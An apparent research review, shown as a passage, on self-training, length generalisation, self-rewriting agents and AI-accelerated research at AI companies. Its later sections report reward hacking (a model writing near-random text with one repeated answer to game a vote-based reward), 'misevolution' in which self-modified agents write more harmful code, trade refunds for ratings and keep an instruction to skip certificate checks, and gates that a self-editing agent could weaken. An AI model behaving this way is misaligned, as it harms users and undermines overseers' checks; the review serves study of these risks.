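| Addition with reversed digits | 16 digits | none | 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 symbols | none | more than 120 symbols |
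| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | length | about 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 by 5 digits | length, and voting among five models | 9 by 9 digits |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | voting among three models | 30 moves |

For reversed addition, Lee and colleagues started with 2 million correct sums and, in each round, added 50,000 that the model had answered itself. By the end, the model had trained on sums almost as long as those in the test. It had therefore progressed from 16 digits to 100 in many small steps, whereas strict length generalisation would require a single step. Still, the researchers never gave it a correct answer to any sum of more than 16 digits.

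Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Lee and colleagues built a test with at least 500 sums for each chain length. A model that started with 10-digit numbers and trained on its own answers for ten rounds was almost perfect on sums written with the digits reversed, even when a carry passed through 20 digits. With digits in the usual order, accuracy on the longest chains was 80 per cent.

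They also fine-tuned pretrained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on reversed addition. The larger model did better on numbers longer than those it had trained on, and both could advance by more digits per round than the small transformer.

### Filtering without the correct answers

Without a filter, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. Most wrong answers were too short, because the models dropped digits or, in multiplication, whole steps of the working. Lee and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the longest one in the same batch and discarded any that were shorter by more than a set amount, which was two tokens for addition. After 60 rounds with this filter, the model was still more than 98 per cent accurate on addition with up to 70 digits.

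Multiplication was harder. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 digits gave poor results, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. Even with this change, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was only 13.7 per cent after seven rounds when the models' answers were not filtered. The researchers then trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On one set of 5-by-6 problems, the models averaged 31 per cent accuracy, but 93.3 per cent of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

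Voting works when models make different mistakes, because they then rarely give the same wrong answer. It can also discard many correct answers. If five models were each right 31 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least four would agree on the right answer to only 3.5 per cent of problems.

For the mazes, Lee and colleagues compared voting with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. Checking that every move followed an open passage helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Voting did about as well as the verifier, although it used only the models' answers.

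### The error avalanche

If a model labels 50,000 new sums with 98 per cent accuracy, the next training set contains 1,000 wrong answers. In the reversed-addition experiment, each round had 1,500 training steps with 1,024 examples per step, half of them from the newest set. The model would train on each wrong answer about 15 times in that round alone.

This does no lasting harm if the model is still 98 per cent accurate at the next length. But if the share of wrong answers doubled in each round, it would rise from 2 per cent to 32 per cent in four rounds, or 16,000 of the 50,000 new answers. Lee and colleagues call this kind of collapse an error avalanche. In their runs, a model's accuracy at the next length was usually lower than that of the labels it had just trained on.

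Researchers tested how many errors a model could tolerate before the errors compounded. They added wrong answers to the training data after 5 or 20 rounds of reversed addition, then continued for five more rounds. The models tolerated errors up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds. Errors that imitated the model's own, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more damage than random numbers. In a separate test, a model still performed well when random numbers of the right length replaced 80 per cent of the newest labels. This is probably because a model can learn a consistent error, such as dropping digits, but random answers have no pattern to learn.

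The models also memorised their mistakes. Lee and colleagues retested a model on 19-digit sums that it had earlier labelled incorrectly, and its accuracy on those sums fell as training continued. A model could still improve on longer sums, apparently by treating the wrong answers as exceptions. A self-training system could therefore become better at a task overall while becoming more likely to repeat particular false answers, which a test of average accuracy might not reveal.

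Training on more self-labelled data can make a model less accurate. Models that were less than 98 per cent accurate on 11-digit sums got worse as the number of different self-labelled sums rose from 10,000 to 1 million, although the total amount of training stayed the same. A larger set contains many more examples of the model's typical errors, whereas a small set repeats the same few.

### Conditions for the loop to work

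The loop needs a known scale of difficulty. The number of digits or maze moves provides one, but there is no agreed scale for mathematical proofs or essays. Lee and colleagues showed that taking larger steps in difficulty as the model improves can speed up the loop, which reached 10-by-10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, they chose those steps using the model's accuracy on test problems with known answers. A system without such answers would need another way to tell how much harder the next problems could safely be.

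*Teaching by Failure* (2025) suggests a way to train without a fixed schedule. A verifier finds problems that the model gets wrong and uses them to choose the next training examples. This substantially improved performance on longer inputs, but it requires a reliable verifier instead of a difficulty scale.

The model must also get some answers right just beyond its training range. Multiplication without written steps did not meet this condition, so self-training could not start. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found a similar limit in ordinary addition. They trained models on numbers of 3 to 7 digits, made sure the models could also add 8-digit numbers, and then applied Lee and colleagues' length filter. The models learned to add 9-digit numbers in the first round but nothing longer in the next 15 rounds. Most of their answers to 10-digit sums were wrong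 but had the right length, so the filter could not remove them.

Shin and colleagues got models to add much longer numbers by building long answers from short ones. For example, a program can join a model's answers 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 to give 1133 + 2244 = 3377. In the direct comparison with the length filter, models trained this way reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97 per cent accuracy at every length.

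Joining the answers to two smaller sums fails when a carry crosses the boundary between them. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, the program would produce 1160 + 2245 = 33105, when the answer is 3405. In their main experiment, Shin and colleagues raised average accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits from 33.5 to 93.7 per cent by removing such cases. The model could still do sums with a carry at the boundary, probably because it had been trained on carries elsewhere.

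A filter can also leave gaps that a model does not fill. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The program joined two strings and kept the longer of their two runs, so no training answer gave a longer run than either piece contained. Overall accuracy was high, but with or without the filter, it was close to zero when a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than any run in either piece. Correct labels are therefore not enough if the training data leaves out the cases that make longer problems different.

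### Generating answers and checking them

Length filters suit only some tasks, so many self-training methods have the model judge its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this can help using the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers the model favours when it checks them, minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. If it accepts 50 of them and 30 of those are right, accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the gap is zero, training on the accepted answers gives the model nothing it did not already have.

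The size of the gap depends on the task and the model. On factual questions it was below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can rarely recognise the right answer. On small Sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, although a solution is easier to check than to find, which should favour self-improvement. A model with 72 billion weights solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and using its own checks raised this by 17 points. The smaller models apparently could not check a grid reliably.

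When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. Lee and colleagues' loop ran for dozens of rounds. One difference is that it supplied longer problems each round, whereas Song and colleagues' models kept practising the same kind of problem. The models in *Mind the Gap* date from 2024 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models check their work.

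### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also harm a model when every answer is correct. If models repeatedly train on text from earlier models, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it. The next model learns from texts in which the phrase is even rarer or absent. Researchers call this loss of variety and quality over successive rounds "model collapse".

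Opinions differ on how easily training on generated data harms a model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of generated data stopped larger training sets from improving a model. Lee and colleagues are more optimistic in their review of the literature. They cite studies in which keeping the original data, instead of replacing it, reduced the risk, as did using a reliable verifier.

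Lee and colleagues followed this advice by keeping the correct short problems in every round. A program also drew the new problems at random, so the model could not narrow their range. A system that writes its own problems as well as its answers would lose this protection, so their success on arithmetic is weak evidence about models that train on their own open-ended text.

### Self-training in large language models

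*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and was rewarded for those whose final answer matched the most common one. After training on two of three training sets, it did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained with correct answers. At its best, it was roughly twice as accurate as the original model.

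On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earned the full reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed a small set of problems with correct answers to choose when to stop.

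*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found the same rise and fall with many kinds of reward based on a model's own agreement or confidence. The paper shows mathematically that such rewards strengthen preferences the model already has. For example, training on the majority vote pushes a model that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time towards giving it 100 per cent of the time. But if the model gives one wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and the right one only 30, training tends to eliminate the right answer. The paper also reports early evidence that training can avoid this collapse when the reward comes from a check that is easier than solving the problem.

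Even a perfect check does not guarantee unlimited progress. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study a model that trains only on answers an external check has accepted. If its current accuracy is x, a slightly simplified form of their guarantee for the next round is

1 − γ − k/√x

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does unusually badly, and k shrinks as the number of questions grows. A more accurate model gets more answers accepted, so it has more to learn from. With γ = 0.05 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30 per cent has a guaranteed accuracy of 58 per cent after one round and 69 after two, then levels off at 71 after three. A model that starts at 4 per cent gets no guarantee, because too few of its answers pass the check. The formula gives only a lower limit, so actual accuracy can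 be higher.

Logic puzzles allow a direct comparison between self-labelling and correct answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 4B, trained on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. The table gives its accuracy, including on larger puzzles that it had not practised:

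| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Model judges its own answers | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Correct answers decide | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% |

Self-training doubled accuracy on the largest puzzles, but training on correct answers helped considerably more. A model with 12 billion weights almost closed the gap by criticising and revising its solutions. It scored 52.8 per cent overall, against 53.6 per cent when trained on correct answers. A model with 1 billion weights gained nothing from revision and often changed right answers to wrong ones. On ordinary mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion weights improved by a few points at most.

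### Sharper skills or new ones

A model may solve more problems after training because it has learned something new, or because it more reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, it has probably made existing abilities more reliable. Qi and colleagues found this pattern, with k = 32, when the model judged its own answers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, pass@k for large k fell over successive rounds, as the models' answers became less varied.

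The same dispute surrounds reinforcement learning in which an external check decides the reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had previously got wrong when giving its most probable answer. Before training, it could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points but lowered the share solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That test had only 30 problems, so the drop is one problem.

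*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a more mixed result from reinforcement learning on a much larger model, with a trillion weights. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The early rise means the model began to solve problems it had almost never solved before, though the paper attributes this to patterns already dormant in the model.

For long problems, the two explanations overlap. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. It has only become more reliable at steps it already knew, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning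 produces new abilities in roughly this way. Self-training can also extend reasoning, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), where several rounds took a model from problems of length 5 to nearly perfect accuracy at length 160.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never completes a solution, because the model never receives a reward. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with chains of five operations on strings. A small transformer that had learned chains of one and two operations never produced a correct five-step answer during reinforcement learning, so its accuracy stayed at zero. They then trained it briefly on answers assembled from its own single steps, although only 77 per cent of these answers were correct. After this warm-up, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 19.2 per cent, with half as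 much generated text in total as in the first attempt. The model generated every step itself, but the researchers had told it how to divide the problem.

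## Theory and experiments on agents that rewrite themselves

An agent that edits its own scaffold usually decides which edits to keep by running each edited version on a set of test tasks and comparing the scores. Testing takes time and money, so the tests tend to be few and fairly short. The agent may then use the edits it keeps on tasks that are much longer or that combine its abilities in new ways.

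Suppose an agent for an online shop writes a function that fetches a customer's orders but reads only the first page of results. The function works for every customer whose orders fit on one page, so it passes any test that includes only those customers. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) planted this bug in an agent to study whether the agent could repair it.

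Small increases in the error rate are also easy to miss on short tasks. If an edit raises the chance of a mistake from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent per step, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, success on 10-step tasks falls from 99 to 98 per cent. Sixty of these tests would produce about one failure with or without the edit. On 500-step tasks, success would fall from 61 to 37 per cent.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, point out that an agent which keeps choosing edits on limited evidence can overfit to that evidence. They do not discuss longer tasks. Extending their point to those tasks is an inference from research on length generalisation, in which good results on short inputs are often weak evidence about long ones.

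Ordinary tests can miss many changes in behaviour even without a difference in length. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on revisions to a small coding agent, in which the software's own tests rejected only 25.3 per cent of the revisions that changed its behaviour. TeSearch, a method that searches for small sets of revealing tests, rejected 59.9 per cent of them. It also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of the revisions that left behaviour unchanged.

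### The Gödel machine's demand for proof

An agent could instead accept an edit only after proving that it helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical system of this kind, the Gödel machine, in the 2000s. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful given its current goals and assumptions.

A proof can cover tasks of every length. For example, one could prove that a function that fetches pages until none are left returns all of a customer's orders, however many there are. But most useful edits do not allow such a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps a coding agent depends on how the underlying language model uses it, and a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Yuan and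 Zhang also prove that no procedure can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement.

An agent that writes ordinary code has no general method for calculating how long its test inputs must be, because no computable formula gives a sufficient training length for all C-RASP programs. It may still be able to prove that a particular edit is correct.

### When a self-changing agent can still learn

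Wang and colleagues ask whether an agent that keeps changing how it learns can still learn reliably from a limited number of examples. They distinguish five things it can change:

- its algorithm, such as the rule for updating its weights
- its representation, which determines what rules it can express
- its architecture, or how information flows between its parts
- its substrate, meaning the type of computer and memory it runs on
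- its metacognition, the procedure that selects and approves edits

At any time, the agent can choose from a set of predictors, rules that give an answer for each input. Wang and colleagues pool the predictors available to every version the agent could reach under its own policy for accepting edits. They measure the pool's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its predictors can give every possible combination of answers.

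In their example, the inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the agent answers "yes" wherever a polynomial is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. It can give any combination of answers to two inputs, but answering "yes, no, yes" to three inputs in increasing order requires a polynomial of degree at least 2. In general, a polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, so the VC dimension is d + 1.

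Now suppose the agent has 10 training examples whose correct answers were chosen by coin flips. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit, because the simpler polynomials are still available. By degree 9 the agent can fit all 10 examples perfectly, but it is still right only half the time on new inputs. If its policy keeps rewarding higher degrees, its capacity grows without limit.

The theorem states that the agent's task remains learnable if and only if the capacity of the whole pool of predictors stays below some fixed number. "Learnable" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of training examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from. With bounded capacity, a large enough sample gives a nearly correct score to every predictor in the pool at once, so the agent can safely compare any number of them. No sample size is enough for every distribution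 if the capacity is unbounded.

The pool of versions an agent can reach can have unbounded capacity even if each version's capacity is limited. A version that contains a single fixed polynomial has a VC dimension of 0, because it can answer each input in only one way. But if the agent can replace that polynomial with any other, the pool contains all polynomials and its capacity is unbounded.

### The two-gate rule

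Wang and colleagues propose two conditions for accepting an edit. The capacity gate requires all the new version's predictors to belong to a family that the designers chose in advance and whose capacity is at most K. The validation gate requires the error on a separate set of examples to fall by at least 2ε + τ. The margin ε covers, with high probability, the gap between measured and true error for every predictor in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting.

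Suppose ε is 3 percentage points and τ is 1 point. An edit must then lower the measured error by 7 points, for instance from 30 to 23 per cent. The old version's true error is at least 27 per cent and the new version's is at most 26 per cent, so the edit is a real improvement.

This guarantee requires many validation examples. The margin ε is proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of examples and δ is the acceptable chance that the margin is too small. With K = 10, δ = 5 per cent and a proportionality constant of 1, a margin of 3 points requires about 14,400 examples. With 60 examples, the margin would be 47 points, so almost no edit could pass.

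The rule also fails if the agent can weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest making them impossible to edit, having an outside system enforce them, or requiring every change to the gates to preserve the limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the gates and whatever enforces them.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the examples in training, validation and later use all come from the same distribution, so it does not cover length generalisation. For example, a family could contain only two rules for parity, one that is always correct and another that is correct up to 20 digits but always wrong on longer strings. This family has a VC dimension of 1, which easily satisfies the theorem's condition. Yet both rules score 100 per cent on any number of strings of up to 20 digits, and the two gates would accept either as a replacement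 for a less accurate rule.

Wang and colleagues note that changing distributions require additional methods, such as giving more weight to test cases that are more common in actual use. This reweighting cannot help if the tests contain no long tasks.

An agent that can rewrite itself as any Python program has unbounded capacity, so it loses the theorem's guarantee, but it may still improve in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts.

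Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a self-improving agent's gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. If its quality score starts at 0.2 and cannot exceed 1, for example, its future gains cannot total more than 0.8. They suggest that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable changes even when the model's weights are frozen. An agent might write a script for isolating tests, then use it in later rounds to check patches that it could not check before.

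Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose adding scaffold capabilities one at a time while keeping the model fixed, but they have not run this experiment. In 401 real development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell from one commit to the next, but sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern. Their set of reachable changes also differs from Wang and colleagues' pool of predictors, and even a bounded pool may contain very good agents. Still, designers may have to choose between a statistical guarantee and open-ended improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that audits may miss scaffold changes made between assessments, because safety frameworks usually schedule new assessments around training.

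### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores. It starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A reasoning model usually reads the log of one of that agent's failed tasks and proposes an improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code.

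Each new agent attempts 10 tasks, then another 50 if it can still edit code. In the main experiment, only agents that solve more than 40 per cent of these tasks and rank among the top two attempt a further 140. The archive keeps any agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because its descendants may do better. The system cannot edit the procedure that manages the archive and selects parents.

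The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The best SWE-bench score was 39 per cent when the original agent wrote all the edits, and 23 per cent without the archive.

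Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, because editing its own scaffold is a coding task. Later systems make more of the improvement process editable. In Pu and colleagues' Hyperagents, an agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its edits, and the experiments compare it with a version in which that procedure is fixed. Evo² trains the model that proposes edits and compares it with an untrained version, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. Such controls matter because extra attempts alone can raise the best score. Pu and colleagues also cite work in which evolving agents could lose their advantage over simple search when both used similar amounts of compute.

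### Transfer to other models and tasks

An edit might work only with the model and benchmark that produced it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore took the best agents from their runs and changed one or the other:

| Agent developed on | Test | Original agent | Self-edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
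| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The edits transferred across models and programming languages. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, but with the self-edited scaffold it did much better. In another experiment, an agent that had practised only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one that had practised on all of them.

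None of these comparisons varies task length alone. The closest is the move from Polyglot to SWE-bench, because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, while SWE-bench tasks may require changes to several. The gain was only 4.5 points, compared with 30 points for the agent developed on SWE-bench itself. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that edits transfer less well to larger tasks.

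### Whether failures guide the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine creates a new agent by editing a parent agent. It picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and shows that failure to the editing process. Rong He used the system's public logs to test whether the failure guides the edit. If it does, the new agent should solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

Across 145 edits, the new agents did no better on the chosen task than on the others. They solved the chosen task 8.3 per cent of the time and the others 11.6 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more on the chosen task. But it cannot detect edits that help equally with every failure, and the system is prompted to make general improvements.

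A typical edit to the SWE-bench agent repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He then simulated runs in which the edits had no benefit on average but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 per cent, close to the 50 per cent in the actual run. Keeping the edits that happen to help is therefore enough to produce such a rise. However, the simulation took its settings from the same runs and does not rule out other explanations. The improvement can still be real, as the transfer tests suggest, but it depends heavily on the tests used to select the edits.

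On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did all the editing. But Rong He found no sign that better agents made better edits.

In a controlled experiment, feedback did guide the edits. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, was shown a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and revised its own instructions. With the revised instructions, it answered that question correctly 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.4 per cent for the other questions it had got wrong. But its overall score fell by an average of 19 points. Many revisions changed the line that controlled the length and format of answers, and more than half of the newly wrong answers ran out of space or had the wrong format. When the original instructions contained deliberate errors, such as a rule to round results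 to the nearest ten, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points.

### Gains on held-out tasks

A follow-up study scored the revisions on questions that had not been used to choose them, and prevented the model from changing the answer format. Eight rounds of revision raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points when the original instructions contained a planted rounding rule. With clean instructions, the average change was less than 1 point. The shop agent improved by 9.8 points without planted bugs when the researcher used knowledge of the correct code to choose which part it should edit. It had been making systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. In these experiments, self-editing helped most when many failures had a single cause that the agent could change.

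Larger systems have also improved on held-out tasks. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies documents from a new field, practises on tasks and edits its instructions, skills and memory. The model and the rest of the scaffold stay fixed. Before keeping an edit, the system repeats the tasks the edit should affect and a sample of those it had already passed. The share of held-out legal tasks on which it met every requirement rose from 30 to 55 per cent with one model and from 35 to 46 per cent with another. These tasks came from the same benchmark as the practice tasks, so they test generalisation to new cases more than to longer ones.

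Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *RSIAgent* that their agent's average score on a set of computer tasks rose from 72 to 79 per cent after it had practised and built up a memory. However, the agent used the final task as a guide when choosing what to practise, so the result does not show whether its memory helps with tasks it did not anticipate.

### Safety behaviour after self-modification

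Tests that measure only performance can also miss changes in how an agent responds to harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and potentially harmful behaviour. It examines changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. In the workflow experiment, an automatic method spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful code, before and after the changes. They also tried adding a short instruction to each changed agent, either to treat its memories only as references or to pay attention to safety when combining answers. The table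 shows how often the agents refused:

| What changed | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The share of requests for which the agent produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent in the memory experiment, and from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent in the workflow experiment. The new workflow looked harmless because it only wrote three answers and combined them, which helps with ordinary programming. However, it tended to favour the most detailed answer even when the request was harmful. The memory comparison does not separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of a longer prompt.

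Retraining had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that had generated their own coding tasks and trained on them. All became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Several had started as base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, so their safety behaviour was limited to begin with. For one of them, additional safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

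A single experience can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a customer service simulation, an agent remained stable for more than 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. In a separate test, researchers wrote the memories themselves and gave them to leading models, which then put past ratings ahead of the interests of customers or the company in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without the memories, the models never did so. The test shows how models respond to misleading experience, but not how often they would accumulate it on their own.

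When agents created a tool for one task and reused it on a similar but security-sensitive one, they acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. This failure to generalise is much like the order-fetching bug, because a tool that is adequate for the first task lacks a check that the second requires.

Unsafe edits can persist through later rounds of improvement. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who gave Hyperagents benchmark tasks involving websites with untrusted security certificates. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

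Developers can make safety part of the test for accepting a change. A method called ReSI, also described by Pu and colleagues, considers only new versions that still follow instructions and help with harmless requests, then keeps the one with the largest gain in safety. Another method, SIGMA, trains a model on tasks and grading rules based on a written specification of how the model should behave. In tests, SIGMA improved safety without reducing general ability. But that result covers only one round of self-training, and the four models that used ReSI went through at most three accepted rounds. It is unclear whether the improvements would last through a process as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds.

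## The record of AI systems used to build AI

The Darwin Gödel Machine edited the code around a fixed model. AI companies now use models in a larger loop to write code, run experiments and monitor training for the models that will replace them. People still direct this work and companies keep much of the evidence secret, so the record is harder to interpret than an experiment on addition.

### Anthropic's rate of progress

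METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models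 are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but says that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether generalisation failures will slow self-improvement, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

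Outsiders cannot compare AECI's benchmark questions with the models' training data, so AECI does not test generalisation the way SCAN or a parity experiment does. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely the scores track ability in less tidy work.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI measures its agents on work its researchers give them. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

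A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, updated these measurements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
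| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling a task's length would cut a success rate of 46 per cent to 21 per cent. The actual rate was 35 per cent. This may be because agents recover from mistakes, or because researchers delegate only the long tasks they expect agents to manage. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not reflect ability alone.

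Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

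These figures come from real work, some of which nobody had done before, but like AECI they do not isolate generalisation. Longer tasks may differ from shorter ones in more than length.

### Choosing experiments on unpublished problems

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight new AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

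Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. If the expert needed 20 processor hours to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Models' speed at finding good solutions is improving much faster than their ability to find better ones.

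Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks in *TasteVal* secret so that no model can train on them. This makes *TasteVal* a better test of generalisation than AECI, although its tasks may still resemble problems in the models' training data. The tasks are also easy to score and small compared with research at a leading company.

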